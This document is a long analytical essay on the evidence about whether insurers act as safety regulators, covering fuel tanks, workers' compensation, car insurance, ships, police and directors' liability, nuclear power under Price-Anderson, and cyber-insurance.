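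Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, compared with a cost of about $2,700 for spending the money a year sooner. Insurers also often refused to cover old tanks that did not meet new federal technical standards, although those standards did not fully apply to existing tanks until the end of 1998.

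| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet the federal standards, but they fell most in Michigan. Yin and colleagues subtract the fall in Illinois from the fall in Michigan and credit private insurance with preventing about 3,200 leaks over eight years, which would have cost some $400 million to clean up. Their method favors Michigan, which started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 27% lower, which means about 2,000 leaks prevented, still a large effect.

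About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from sites that stayed open throughout the period, where owners took more of their old tanks out of service. Most of the rest came from sites that closed. About the same share of sites closed in Michigan as in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier.

The main weakness is that only one state changed its system. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in the records, but not for the possibility that something else that happened in Michigan after 1995 affected the results. Owners might also have hidden leaks to protect their premiums, but this is unlikely to explain much, because the state inspected regularly and failing to report a leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day. Nine more states later closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues hoped that other researchers would repeat the study there.

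Michigan's tank owners were insured throughout the study, moving from a badly designed form of insurance to a better one. The study therefore shows that pricing by risk can undo the carelessness that a flat fee encourages, but not that insurance is better than none. In theory, insurance might have been better than none here. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines after a leak do too little to deter small firms, which often can't pay them. An insurer collects its premium before the leak, when the firm can still pay.

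### Employers and monitored drivers

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays employees injured at work, whoever was at fault. Most American states require employers to have it. Insurers often adjust the premium to the employer's own claims record, a practice called experience rating, so a dangerous factory pays more than a safe one in the same trade.

In the late 1980s the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared workplace death rates across American states and industries with the benefits that workers' compensation paid. They estimated that without the scheme's incentives, death rates would have been at least a fifth higher. In their Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue write that experience rating seems to have improved safety mostly at larger firms. One would expect this, because an insurer can learn very little from the record of a ten-person firm, which may go decades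 without a serious injury, but gets new evidence every year from a firm with ten thousand employees.

However, an employer that paid the same benefits itself would also have had a reason to prevent injuries. Moore and Viscusi therefore provide better evidence for making employers pay than for involving insurers. States with generous benefits may also have differed in other ways that affected safety.

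Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied data from an American car insurer that offered new customers a discount for letting a device in the car record their driving for a few months. Drivers who accepted became about 30% safer while the device was recording. This evidence is unusually direct because the change was in the insurer's ability to see how its customers drove. But the drivers were volunteers, and most customers declined the offer. The comparison is again between two kinds of insurance, rather than between insurance and no insurance, since the same drivers were covered with or without the device.

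### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

The best-known unfavourable study does look at people who would otherwise have had no insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used records from all fifty American states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made car insurance compulsory. They looked only at changes in the number of uninsured drivers that resulted from the new laws. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would be misleading, because drivers may decide whether to buy insurance partly according to how dangerous the roads are.

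The compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that road deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point drop in that share. In a typical state with about 1,000 deaths a year, each point would mean roughly 20 to 26 more deaths. They attribute the increase to moral hazard, because people whom the law pushed into buying insurance had less to lose from an accident and drove less carefully.

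Taken at face value, these figures imply that a typical compulsory insurance law raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear increase. Their main estimate was slightly negative and could have been due to chance. The laws appeared to raise deaths only when they also accounted for how states enforced them, and in that analysis enforcement appeared to reduce deaths.

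They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, and that this offset the carelessness of the newly insured. This is plausible, but it does not fully reconcile the results. Their 2% figure also comes from changes in deaths when the laws changed, so any offset should have reduced it too. The two estimates may differ partly because they cover different years, since the data on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. The 2% figure is better treated as a warning that insurance may make drivers less careful than as a measurement of the effect.

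Other studies also suggest that car insurance can lead to more road deaths. *On the Road Again* followed American states from 1982 to 2006 and found higher death rates where the law required drivers to buy more cover. Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurer and have only a limited right to sue each other. They estimate that these limits on lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%, though earlier researchers disagreed about whether no-fault laws raised or lowered deaths. This result is more about the threat of being sued than about insurance itself, but it suggests that drivers respond to that threat, which liability insurance weakens.

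This evidence fits Shavell's warning that compulsory cover can make carelessness worse when insurers cannot observe how careful people are. For most of the period Cohen and Dehejia studied, car insurers knew their customers' ages, addresses and past accidents, but could not see how they drove day to day. The evidence does not settle whether compulsory car insurance is a good idea, because such insurance also compensates people who have been hurt.

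### Ships worth more at the bottom of the sea

If insurance pays more than the property is worth, it weakens the incentive to be careful and also lets the owner profit from a loss. In 1873 the British member of Parliament Samuel Plimsoll published *Our Seamen*, which accused some shipowners of sending rotten and overloaded ships to sea insured for more than their value. An owner who insured a £6,000 ship for £9,000 gained £3,000 if it sank. The crew had no part in the insurance contract, and a sailor who signed on and then refused to sail could go to prison.

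The insurers had good reason to object to over-insurance, since they paid the claims. But each underwriter usually insured only a small part of a ship, so none had much to gain by investigating a suspicious loss or fighting the owner in court. American fire insurers had the same problem when twenty companies split the cover on a large building.

Parliament passed a law in 1876 that required ships to carry a mark, now called the Plimsoll line, showing how deeply they could be loaded. Owners could choose where to paint it until a law of 1890 took that choice away. It is hard to know how many owners hoped their ships would sink. Even those who did not had a reason to overload them, because a fuller ship earned more on each voyage it survived, and insurance reduced the owner's loss if it sank. Whatever the owners' motives, the remedy came from a politician and the law. The insurers did little,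 although they had the financial interest and much of the information.

### Company directors and police officers

Some kinds of insurance are hard to study with accident statistics, so researchers have asked the people who work in them. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company. An insurer that could owe tens of millions of dollars after an accounting fraud would seem to have a strong reason to watch its customers' accounts and management.

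Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers in the market for directors' and officers' liability insurance during the 2000s and found that insurers did very little monitoring. *The Dark Side of Insurance* quotes an earlier article by Abraham, which says that these insurers "do almost nothing to monitor the behavior of the corporations that they insure". It adds that advice could backfire, because if an insurer warns a director about a danger that then materialises, the warning helps to prove that the director knew about it. Insurers can charge more to companies that look badly run, but for a large company the premium is a small expense, and the shareholders pay it, so it puts little pressure on the managers whose conduct matters.

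Insurers of police departments seem to do more. Rappaport (2016) notes that most small and mid-sized American municipalities buy liability insurance, which covers lawsuits over police misconduct. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Law Enforcement and Liability Insurance*, a law firm's account of his research, police departments do not treat this insurance as permission for misconduct, because insurers act as regulators in the background.

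Rappaport sorts police misconduct by how large the resulting claims are and how long they take to arrive. He considers insurers a plausible substitute for some government regulation of police violence, but not, at present, of the misconduct that leads to wrongful convictions. A shooting usually produces a claim fairly soon, while the insurer can still raise the premium or insist on new training. A man imprisoned because a detective hid evidence may not be able to sue for twenty years. By then the detective has probably retired, and the town may have changed insurers several times.

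This research is better at explaining how insurers behave than at measuring what they achieve. None of it compares injuries in insured towns with injuries in similar uninsured ones. Large cities generally pay their own claims, but they differ from small towns in too many ways for a comparison to be very informative.

### Abraham and Schwarcz's case against insurers as regulators

In 2022 Abraham and Schwarcz combined the doubts into a general argument. They first object to how people count success. Suppose an uninsured factory would have ten accidents a year. With insurance and no safeguards, its managers relax and it has fourteen. The insurer then adds a deductible and regular inspections, which reduce the number to eleven. The insurer can truthfully report that it prevented three accidents, but there is still one more than there would have been without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz believe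 that most of what passes for loss prevention works this way, reducing accidents that insurance itself caused.

Insurers struggle to bring accidents back down to the number that would happen without insurance, let alone below it. *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation* (Abraham, 2015) describes an ideal in which insurance would cover only the losses that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost. Real insurers cannot separate those losses from the others, so some accidents happen that an uninsured owner would have prevented.

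Competition also makes it harder for insurers to reduce accidents. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose customers to a less demanding rival. Insurers seeking market share may also charge dangerous customers too little, which gives those customers less reason to reduce their risks.

An insurer that discovers a useful precaution has trouble keeping the benefit. If there are ten equal-sized insurers, and a research project that costs $5 million would reduce the industry's claims by $20 million, the project is worth doing for the industry as a whole. But every insurer can use the results once they are known, so the one that paid for the research saves only $2 million on its own claims and loses $3 million overall. *The Dark Side of Insurance* points out that the benefit may also go to customers, since a customer who has become safe enough may decide he no longer needs insurance.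 Most policies last a year, so if a precaution takes five years to pay for itself, much of the saving may go to the customer's later insurers.

Finally, an insurer has easier ways to protect itself than reducing the risk. It can raise the price, exclude the danger or stop selling the policy. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) describes American home insurers responding to climate change by raising premiums, limiting cover and leaving some markets. A higher premium may discourage somebody from building on a floodplain, but a cap or an exclusion mostly leaves the owner with the loss, which *The Dark Side of Insurance* calls loss-shifting. An insurer saves as much by refusing to pay a $100,000 claim as by preventing a $100,000 fire, and refusing is often less work.

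### How the defenders reply

Ben-Shahar and Logue think competition favours safety. If a $200 device prevents $500 of expected claims, an insurer can require it and cut the premium by $400, leaving the insurer $100 better off and the customer $200 better off. A rival that ignores the device has to charge more. This works well if the precaution is cheap, the customer can see the saving and the insurer can check that the device is there, but less well for something like a company's attitude to risk, which nobody can inspect.

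Insurers also have a partial answer to the problem of shared benefits. LoJack transmitters discourage thieves from stealing even cars without them, because thieves can't tell which cars have one. A car owner has no reason to pay for his neighbours' protection, but an insurer with many customers in the same city does, because it covers some of those neighbours. Similarly, in the research example, an insurer with half the market would save $10 million by spending $5 million, so it would fund the research alone. Where no company is that large, insurers have sometimes split the bill, as they did for Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Abraham and Schwarcz therefore explain why a lone insurer does little research, but they underrate what insurers have done together.

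Sharkey (2012), in *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, reviewed Ben-Shahar and Logue's work sympathetically but noted that some of their claims had not yet been tested empirically. That criticism is still fair, because the strongest evidence for their view, the fuel tank study, was published before their article and does not compare insured firms with uninsured ones.

Trout accepts that insurers have succeeded in some cases and failed in others, and explains the difference partly by who gets hurt. A company that sells dangerous toasters will lose customers, so it has a reason to make the toasters safer even if nobody sues, and insurance can add little. A company whose accidents hurt strangers doesn't face that pressure from its customers. Managers are also most overconfident about rare disasters, so Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the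 company's customers.

His account fits the Michigan result quite well. A leaking tank poisons the neighbours' wells but gives motorists no reason to buy their petrol elsewhere, and small stations could go bankrupt instead of paying. His account is harder to apply to driving. An uninsured driver with few assets has little fear of a lawsuit, so an insurer should be able to improve his behaviour considerably. But until recently insurers did not do so because they could not see how he drove.

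### Could insurers profit from danger?

*The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further than Abraham and Schwarcz, arguing that insurers as a group benefit if the world stays somewhat dangerous. Too much danger would hurt them, because premiums would rise so high that people would give up risky activities or go without cover.

The most persuasive example in *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) is kidnap and ransom insurance. It helps a victim's family or employer pay the ransom, which makes kidnapping more profitable, and more kidnapping leads more people to buy the insurance. Here the insurance encourages a criminal, rather than the policyholder, to cause the loss. The paper explains that insurers' usual methods are poorly suited to this problem. A deductible may make a traveller more careful about where he goes, but it doesn't make him a less attractive target for kidnappers.

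The evidence that insurers deliberately preserve risks is much weaker. *The Dark Side of Insurance* reports that car insurers have tried to slow down self-driving cars, which forecasters expected to cut fatal crashes by 90% and shrink car insurance by about 60% by 2050. It relies on commentators for this claim, and an insurer might have honest doubts about a new technology. It also suggests that insurers could coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, but its members are state regulators, so insurers would have to work through the officials who supervise them.

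Car insurers' long campaign for airbags is substantial evidence on the other side, although they might have been less keen on it if they could simply have raised their prices. An interest in lasting danger may explain why insurers are sometimes passive, but there is less evidence that it has often made them work against safety.

### When insurance goes with fewer accidents

Nearly all the favourable results come from dangers that an insurer can observe before an accident. Records show the age and construction of a fuel tank, just as they showed whether a cotton mill had sprinklers. Insurers can observe how someone drives only if the car has a recording device. They have mostly given up trying to observe the judgement or honesty of a company's directors.

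Insurance is also more likely to reduce accidents when claims arrive quickly and often enough for the insurer to learn from them, as they do with large employers and police violence. Abraham says that selling insurance without data on the overall risk is more like gambling than insuring. An insurer without such data can hardly tell a customer which precautions are worth a discount.

Insurance is most likely to reduce accidents among firms that must hold it and could not themselves pay for the harm they might do. Federal law required Michigan's tank owners to have cover, so they could not escape a strict insurer by going without. They could look for a more lenient one, but all the insurers charged more for old steel tanks, and one refused to cover the oldest.

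The type of insurer also matters. The Cato Institute article contrasts two insurers that might pay when a faulty product injures someone. The victim's health insurer does not know which products its customers own and charges them all the same. The manufacturer's liability insurer examines the company's designs, suppliers and quality checks. A state fund with a flat fee is worse than either, because it has no reason to ask about the risk and its price does not reflect it. The New England factory mutuals had an advantage over all three, because their owners also owned the insured mills and would have gained nothing from keeping fires common.

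The effect of insurance is hardest to judge for catastrophes. *The Dark Side of Insurance* is sceptical overall but makes an exception for extreme losses that strike many policyholders at once, because an insurer that could be bankrupted by such losses has a strong reason to prevent them. Trout also expects insurance to bring the largest benefit when it covers catastrophes. Yet home insurers facing worse storms and floods have often protected themselves by leaving the market. An insurer is more likely to invest in prevention if it cannot easily withdraw and its customers can reduce the danger, and a homeowner can do little about a hurricane. The studies with measured results all concern accidents that happen hundreds or thousands of times a year, so they cannot show whether insurers would do as well with a disaster that has never happened.

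## What did insurance contribute to nuclear safety?

A reactor accident could harm thousands of people at once, and when American insurers first agreed to cover reactors, they had almost no past accidents on which to base their prices. Nuclear power therefore shows how insurers handle rare disasters of this kind, which studies of fuel tanks and car crashes cannot show. The insurers inspect and rate reactors, and the companies that run them own a mutual insurer and support a body that inspects their plants. But a federal agency has licensed commercial reactors from the start, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

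### Why insurers would cover only part of the risk

A 1954 law allowed private companies to use nuclear fuel under federal licence. The fullest official history of what followed is *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report to Congress that Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. *Response Sheet* (2021), in which NRC chairman Hanson approved the report, includes a nearly final draft. The insurers supplied much of the draft's chapter on insurance, so its praise for them deserves some caution.

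Car insurers learn from a steady flow of claims, which reactors did not produce because there were only a few of them and a serious accident was unlikely. Such an accident might also cost more than insurers could pay. In 1956 insurers formed a pool in which each company took a fixed share of every policy. The pool offered $60 million of liability cover, when insurers had never offered more than $15 million to any other American industry.

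This was still far less than a bad accident might cost. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. Operators of large reactors had to buy as much private cover as they could get, which was $60 million, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. Nobody would owe anything above the combined $560 million.

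### Who would pay for an accident now?

Operators later took over the government's promise. In 1975 Congress required them to pay up to $5 million for each large reactor if an accident anywhere in the country cost more than the private cover. This payment is called a retrospective premium because it is due only after the loss. When the 80th large reactor was licensed in November 1982, the operators' commitments totalled $400 million. With the $160 million that the pool then offered, this reached the old limit of $560 million, so the government no longer had to promise anything for large reactors.

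The limit has since risen with the number of reactors and the size of the payments. The table uses current amounts from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Source of money | Most it would pay for one accident |
|---|---|
| The pool's policy for the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums of $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
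| A 5% surcharge on those premiums, if the money runs short | About $0.75 billion |
| Congress | Whatever it decides at the time |

The industry's liability therefore stops at a little over $16 billion. Operators would pay most of this after an accident, rather than into a fund beforehand. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the pool would pay the first $500 million and the operators would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. They can pay in instalments. In 2020 an operator could owe at most $137.6 million per reactor, with no more than $20.5 million due in any one year, so a full payment would have taken nearly seven years.

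Even $16 billion might not cover the damage from a severe accident. According to the draft that Hanson approved, operators' own studies of the most extreme accidents estimated the economic cost outside the plant at between $6 billion and $57 billion. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 caused more than $200 billion of damage. Home insurance would not cover the losses of people living near an American plant, because ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

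### One defendant and no need to prove fault

The law channels liability to the operator. The operator's insurance covers anyone who might be legally responsible for an accident, including the firms that designed the reactor or maintained its equipment. A victim can claim from the operator without finding out which company made the mistake.

Channelling also helps insurers. If every supplier bought its own policy, a single accident could lead to claims under all of them, and insurers would have to offer less cover on each policy to limit their total losses. But channelling also leaves suppliers with less to fear from a lawsuit over a faulty part.

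Since 1966, special rules have applied to accidents that the NRC declares extraordinary nuclear occurrences, meaning large releases with severe effects outside the plant. Operators and their insurers must then give up most of their legal defences. A claimant must show an injury or damaged property, the size of the loss, and that the released material caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Proving the cause can still be difficult, since a cancer may appear decades after the exposure.

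The system's only major test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered the worst nuclear accident in American history. Insurance had not prevented the accident, but it compensated people quickly. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to the families, who later returned several thousand dollars they had not spent, and covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The pool eventually paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Other operators did not have to contribute because the pool had $140 million of cover available.

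### What the pool's inspectors do

The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, says in *Engineering for Safety* that its engineers follow a plant through design, construction and operation. They collect information for setting the premium and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful.

Forbes (1980), an engineer at the pool, explained that its inspectors focused on a plant's programmes and management, to complement the government's inspections. Forbes paid particular attention to how plants protected their workers from radiation. The policies were meant for major accidents, but claims over routine exposure at work were becoming a more realistic source of losses for the pool.

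The pool's claims record supports that judgement. From 1957 to 2018 it paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, less than a seventh of it for Three Mile Island. Most of the other claims under the Price-Anderson system came from workers, or from neighbours who blamed a plant's normal releases of radiation. The pool therefore had a regular financial reason to look at everyday radiation safety, while a meltdown was a much more remote threat.

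Inspectors' findings also affect a plant's premium through an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge. Trout, citing John Gudgel's doctoral research, reports that this factor tends to agree with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (2023) also presents evidence of a relationship between premiums and key measures of safety.

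These correlations suggest that the insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, but they do not show that the premiums made any plant safer. The premiums would partly agree with the NRC anyway, because the pool considers a plant's record with the NRC when it sets them.

The premiums are probably too small to make reactors much safer by themselves. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, while a large reactor sells electricity worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A 20% surcharge for poor management would add about $220,000. The price usually depends most on the reactor's size and location, which the operator can do little about once the plant is running. If the pool has made reactors safer, its engineers' advice has probably mattered more than its prices.

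### Operators who pay for each other's accidents

The Three Mile Island accident did far more financial damage inside the plant than outside it. The clean-up took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the pool paid for liability claims and legal costs. The NRC worried that other operators might be unable to afford such a clean-up, so it began requiring operators to insure their own sites against damage. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

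Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the power companies' mutual insurer, currently sells this cover. According to AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, NEIL can charge each member ten times its annual premium after heavy losses, though it has never done so. NEIL has also taken on part of the pool's liability risk, which was 27% of each policy in 2019. A careless operator can therefore cost other operators money even if the damage is too small to trigger the retrospective premiums.

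After the accident the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads the best methods. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes INPO as very effective, relying largely on Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other*. When one power company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the exceptional step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

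Because operators might owe money for each other's accidents, they have a reason to support such a body, but not to do its work alone. Suppose a $1 million programme at one badly run plant would remove a 1-in-5,000 chance of an accident that used up all $15 billion of retrospective premiums. The programme would save the industry $3 million on average, but a company with a single reactor would save only about $32,000. It is therefore worth paying for only if many companies share the cost.

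Operators had other, probably stronger, reasons to police each other. Another accident could turn the public against nuclear power and bring stricter rules for every plant, including the safest. Trout attributes the success of self-regulation partly to peer pressure, the constant threat of government action, and this shared dependence on public trust.

Insurance did give INPO some extra leverage, because NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. An operator that left INPO would risk losing its NEIL membership, and with it the property insurance that the NRC requires and nobody else sells. This leverage depends on the federal rule that makes the insurance compulsory. Britain's boiler insurers had far less power in 1870, when an owner who lost his policy could keep running the boiler.

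### Pricing without a record of losses

The pool's underwriters still can't calculate a premium from past claims because there have been too few accidents. Instead, they compare reactors by type, size, location, containment and operating history, and then use their judgement.

Nuclear insurers correct for mistakes in their premiums afterwards. They put about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve for ten years, then refund part of it depending on the whole industry's claims. Operators got back 92% of the reserve premiums they paid in 2008, but only 21% of those they paid in 1989. The refund gives each operator another small financial stake in how its competitors behave.

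Premiums can also show roughly how often insurers expect an accident. If insurers charge $1 million a year for $400 million of cover, and every claim would use the full amount, they break even with one accident in 400 years. According to Trout, a 1981 study found that the premiums insurers were charging implied about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The Rasmussen report, which the government commissioned in the 1970s, had estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout concludes that the insurers' figure was more accurate, based on a 1992 study for the NRC that looked back at what had actually happened.

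This counts in the insurers' favour, though it may show caution more than foresight. Premiums have to cover expenses and profit as well as expected claims, and insurers usually charge extra when they are very uncertain. About half of what operators paid in 1981 went back to them ten years later. The pool also had little reason to keep its price low, since operators had to buy this liability cover and no one else sold it.

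The insurers' figure has matched the record less well since Three Mile Island. American reactors have run for a combined 4,000 years or so since then. At the insurers' rate of one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten, but there have been none. The draft that Hanson approved puts the chance of core damage at about 0.5% a year for the whole country, or one in 19,000 a year for each reactor. That is close to Rasmussen's estimate, but it does not prove him right about the reactors of the 1970s, because both the plants and their supervision changed after 1979.

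Insurers have also not become much more willing to cover nuclear risk. The pool originally offered $60 million of coverage, equivalent to $546 million in 2019 prices, but it offered only $450 million in 2019. According to the American Nuclear Society, the limit rose to $500 million in January 2024, still less than the original limit after inflation. Trout sees a sign of growing confidence in the pool's members passing less of the risk to other insurers. They kept 66% of it in 2019, up from 31% in 1998. But the number of companies in the liability pool fell from 47 to 23 over the same period. Mergers and changes in the pool's business explain some of the departures, but several members left after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one left after Fukushima.

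The pool has therefore learned to price the first $500 million of liability for an accident. Nobody prices the next $15 billion by each plant's risk, because operators owe the same retrospective premium for every reactor.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap shifts part of the cost of an accident to the public. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) calls the law a massive subsidy that encourages companies to build reactors in risky places. The economist Anthony Heyes writes that the law has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants.

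The value of the liability cap depends on the chance of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. If an accident caused $57 billion of damage, the industry would pay about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $41 billion. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor, the cap is worth about $410,000 a year per reactor to the operator. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cap is worth $4.1 million a year, nearly four times the average liability premium for a single reactor.

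Trout, who wants a similar law for AI developers, replies that even without a cap, operators could not pay all the damages from a large enough accident. Victims may do better with a high cap and compulsory insurance than with an unlimited claim against an insolvent power company. This is a good defence of the cap, but it does not address the complaint about how operators share the cost below it. In the $10 billion accident, the company that caused the damage would owe $100 million per reactor in retrospective premiums, the same as a company that was not at fault. The obligation is also the same whether a reactor is near a large city or in a desert.

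Operators have some incentive to consider the dangers of a particular plant, although Legal Planet concludes that they have none. The insurance pool charges more for a reactor in a crowded area, and an operator that wrecks its reactor loses the income from it. But these incentives reflect only a small part of the harm that a severe accident could do to the neighbours.

### Sharing the credit with the regulator

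Unlike the early boiler and fire insurers, nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a regulator that can refuse a licence. They describe their own inspections as a supplement to the government's. In 1988 the NRC told every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and it has since built a risk model for each plant. Its main inspection programme produced 422 findings in 2019, and more than 99% of them were of very low significance.

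Researchers cannot compare insured reactors with uninsured ones, because the law requires commercial operators to have insurance. Comparing the years before and after Three Mile Island does not help much either, because the NRC began giving more weight to severe accidents after 1979, around the same time that the industry set up INPO and operators had to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites.

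## Has cyber-insurance improved computer security?

For most of two decades, cyber-insurers did not do for computers what Hartford Steam Boiler had done for boilers, although many people expected them to and they were much freer than nuclear insurers to set their own standards. They rarely inspected customers' systems and learned little from the attacks they covered. After heavy losses around 2020 they became stricter, which probably raised the minimum standard of security at many firms, but there is little good evidence that this reduced attacks.

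### What a cyber policy covers

A cyber policy covers both the policyholder's own losses and its liability to others. If criminals lock a retailer's files, the policy may pay for investigators, data recovery, income lost while systems are down, and sometimes the ransom. If they also steal customers' records, it may pay for the lawsuits that follow. According to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), insurers commonly exclude war, attacks by governments and failures of the electricity grid.

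Insurers have sold separate cyber policies since about 2000 (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, *Lessons Lost*, 2023). Lawsuits shaped the early market. A 2002 California law made companies notify people whose personal data had been stolen, and the victims began to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, cite a 2015 study in which the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses and $170,000 in notifications. Insurers offered to pay the legal bills, so from early on they had a strong interest in limiting lawsuits after a breach as well as in preventing breaches.

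In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to make the cyber-insurance market grow, because officials believed that more insurance would bring better security. They expected insurers to learn from claims which protections worked and to give discounts to firms that adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements at each annual renewal, while a government rule might take years. Academic researchers had made similar predictions, but Woods and Böhme's *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (2021) reports that these had so far not come true.

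### Questionnaires instead of inspections

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber-insurance has done little to strengthen security. Wolff is a professor of cybersecurity policy, and Schwarcz had already argued, in work with Abraham, that insurers make weak regulators. Most insurers rely on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a firm uses multi-factor authentication, meaning that users must give a second proof of identity besides a password. The firm may answer yes in good faith even though a few old accounts lack it, and an attacker needs only one of those accounts to get in.

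Most insurers then set the price by the firm's revenue and industry, so a firm that spends more on security may see no change in its premium. FDD's *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Securing the Private Sector* (2019) had already observed that insurers were not using premiums to reward security. It attributed this to a shortage of data on which products and habits made a measurable difference.

Security companies scan firms from outside and give them scores that help to predict attacks. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen tested whether these scores influenced insurers, using American data for 2019 to 2022 from one of the largest insurance brokers. According to a summary by the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, the scores had no clear effect on which firms got cover or what they paid. Insurers relied more on the firms' descriptions of themselves.

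Ning also found that insurers controlled their losses mainly by capping cover, especially for large firms. A low cap gives the insurer less reason to inspect, as it did with the £100 boiler policies of Victorian Britain. It also gives the customer less reason to improve security. The Geneva Association gives the example of a policy that pays at most $100,000. A $10,000 saving on the premium is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

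Ning found no evidence that firms became riskier after they bought cyber-insurance, even if the insurance did little to make them more careful.

Many insurers lack the expertise to inspect computer systems thoroughly, and customers dislike such inspections. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that many insurers kept their questionnaires despite having more accurate methods available, to avoid upsetting clients who could go to a competitor. Fuel tanks were easier to check and, unlike computer systems, hardly changed during the year.

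### Lawyers and the missing breach reports

Cyber-insurers have struggled to compile a record of causes comparable to Atkinson's table of mill fires. For years, American companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other incidents, and they had good reasons not to disclose the rest. Even insurers' claims files do not always record which protections the victim had.

Part of the explanation is how insurers handle a claim. The victim calls a hotline, usually run by a law firm, which recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. A lawyer often then hires and directs them. If customers sue in an American court, they can demand relevant documents, and a report tracing the breach to a missed software update would help their case. The law may protect the report if investigators prepared it to help a lawyer advise the victim, but sharing it with an insurer could forfeit that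 protection.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about the effects of legal privilege. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. They also routinely refused to give insurers written findings. Woods and colleagues conducted 69 interviews and likewise found that insurers relied on spoken reports. The two studies share three authors, so they do not independently confirm each other. However, Woods and colleagues checked their findings with people in the industry and dropped one that practitioners disputed.

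Insurers have a financial reason to pay lawyers who keep information from them. A lawyer who prevents a damaging report can save the insurer a large settlement on the current claim, while the report's lessons would mostly help with future claims, including competitors' claims. The law firm Mullen Coughlin was on the approved lists of 20 of the 24 insurers that Woods and colleagues studied in 2022, so a few firms' habits can affect much of the market.

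Better records would still have had limited value, because attackers change their methods. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs now also threaten to publish stolen data.

### What changed after the ransomware losses

Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. According to Currat and colleagues, many also limited ransomware cover and demanded stronger protections, including multi-factor authentication, software that monitors each computer for intruders, and networks divided into sections so that an intruder cannot move freely. Insurers also began to ask for reliable backups, which let a victim restore its files without paying the ransom.

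CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, because federal laws covered only narrow sectors. But it concludes that the cyber-insurance market matured without developing a way to verify what customers were doing.

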